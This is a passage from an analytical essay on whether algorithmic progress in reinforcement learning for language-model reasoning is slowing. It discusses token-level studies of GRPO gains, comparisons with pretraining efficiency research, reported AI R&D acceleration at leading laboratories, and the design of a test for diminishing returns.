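### A few token choices

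An October 2026 experiment found that most of the gain came from a small share of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers again, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token.

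This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

Even a small share of tokens can carry a lot of information. Answers written this way averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per answer, and each one changes what the base model writes next. The choices were also hard to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token at the same positions, the score reached only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit either.

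These results help explain why so many algorithms score about the same. If most of the gain on a given backbone comes from a limited set of choices, and part of it from an opening word, any algorithm that finds those choices will get most of the gain. The results also suggest some room for improvement. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, so higher accuracy does not have to reduce coverage. However, the combination runs both models at every step, and nobody has shown that a training algorithm can produce the same result in one model.

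This kind of limit is specific to each backbone. Gains on R1-Distill 1.5B may be shrinking because researchers have already achieved most of the improvement possible with that model, which dates from January 2025. In that case, the trend is weak evidence about backbones with more room to improve.

### Where the effort went

The number of new methods has grown quickly. Zhou's comparison covers 12 distinct methods. PPO dates from 2017, GRPO and RLOO from 2024, and the other nine from 2025. At least a dozen more variants followed in 2026, including DHPO, HISPO, IS-GRPO, RGRA, AVSPO and VEPO. These counts are minimums from a small sample, so they give only a rough idea of the increase. Experiments also began using more compute. The ScaleRL study used four times as many GPU-hours to compare methods as DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero.

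Smaller gains in the table despite larger effort would fit fishing-out if the effort had gone toward the same goal, but much of it went elsewhere. From June 2025, laboratories worked mainly on keeping long runs from collapsing, which scores from short runs do not measure. Other teams moved to agents that search, write programs or use a command line, where new tasks and checking programs can matter more than the loss function. AIME scores do not measure most of that work.

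### The comparison with pretraining

Research on pretraining covers a longer period. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from by removing individual improvements from small models and measuring the extra compute needed.

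Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate factors gave 21.7, but the changes together gave only 7.9, so the improvements overlapped, much as reinforcement learning tricks do. The team accounted for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold, and two changes contributed 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Switching from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and better balancing model size and training data contributed a factor of 3.7.

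The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from a factor of 7.9 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. The factor of 352 is a long extrapolation to the budgets of 2023 from models with at most 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to the fitted curves. The general finding is more secure than the exact figures. A researcher who tested only small changes on small models would have seen years of minor gains and missed most of the progress.

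The same may be true of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero gained 2.95 in log-odds by moving from no verifiable rewards to GRPO, while no later algorithmic change in the table gained more than 0.85. Short tests would also have missed the benefit of ScaleRL's longer answers and larger batches. One would expect a long run of small gains after a large change, whether or not another is coming.

Gundlach and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their calculation. They cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much pretraining compute, but that single figure covers the whole shift. None of the comparisons of GRPO variants described so far takes a series of training recipes in date order and expresses their gains as equivalent increases in compute. Even then, the results would depend on the baseline. In one of Gundlach and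 colleagues' examples, the same sequence of models improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and by 0% when measured against ordinary transformers.

### Progress at the leading laboratories

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their full reinforcement learning recipes, so the table may leave out the best recent ideas. Measures of overall capability show no slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The speedup began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

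METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the most direct look inside a laboratory in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

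This finding counts against a general slowdown in AI research, but it does not separate the contribution of reinforcement learning algorithms from other causes. Better data, new training tasks and faster engineering could all produce the same acceleration. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. If AI assistance makes researchers more productive, progress can speed up even as each new idea becomes harder to find.

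### What a proper test would need

A proper test would retrain recipes from different dates on the same backbones, tune each recipe equally, and use test problems written after the backbones' training data was collected. It would run each recipe several times for long enough to fit a curve, then report the ceiling and the compute needed to reach a given score. Six recipes with four runs each at JustRL's length would take about 276,000 GPU-hours, or $552,000 at $2 an hour, before any tuning. That is less compute than the ScaleRL study used, but it would cover only one small model. At least one much larger backbone would be needed to detect changes whose benefit grows with scale.

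The test would also need a record of research effort, including researchers' time, experimental compute and failed ideas. With $A$ now standing for the efficiency of the best recipe, $\dot{A}$ for its growth and $L$ for effort, Jones's model becomes

$$\log(\dot{A}/L) = \log \nu + \phi \log A.$$

Plotting the left side against $\log A$ would give a line with slope $\phi$, and a negative slope would be evidence of fishing-out. Six recipes give only five points. Laboratories do not publish their failed experiments, so outsiders cannot yet measure $L$ for any of the recipes.
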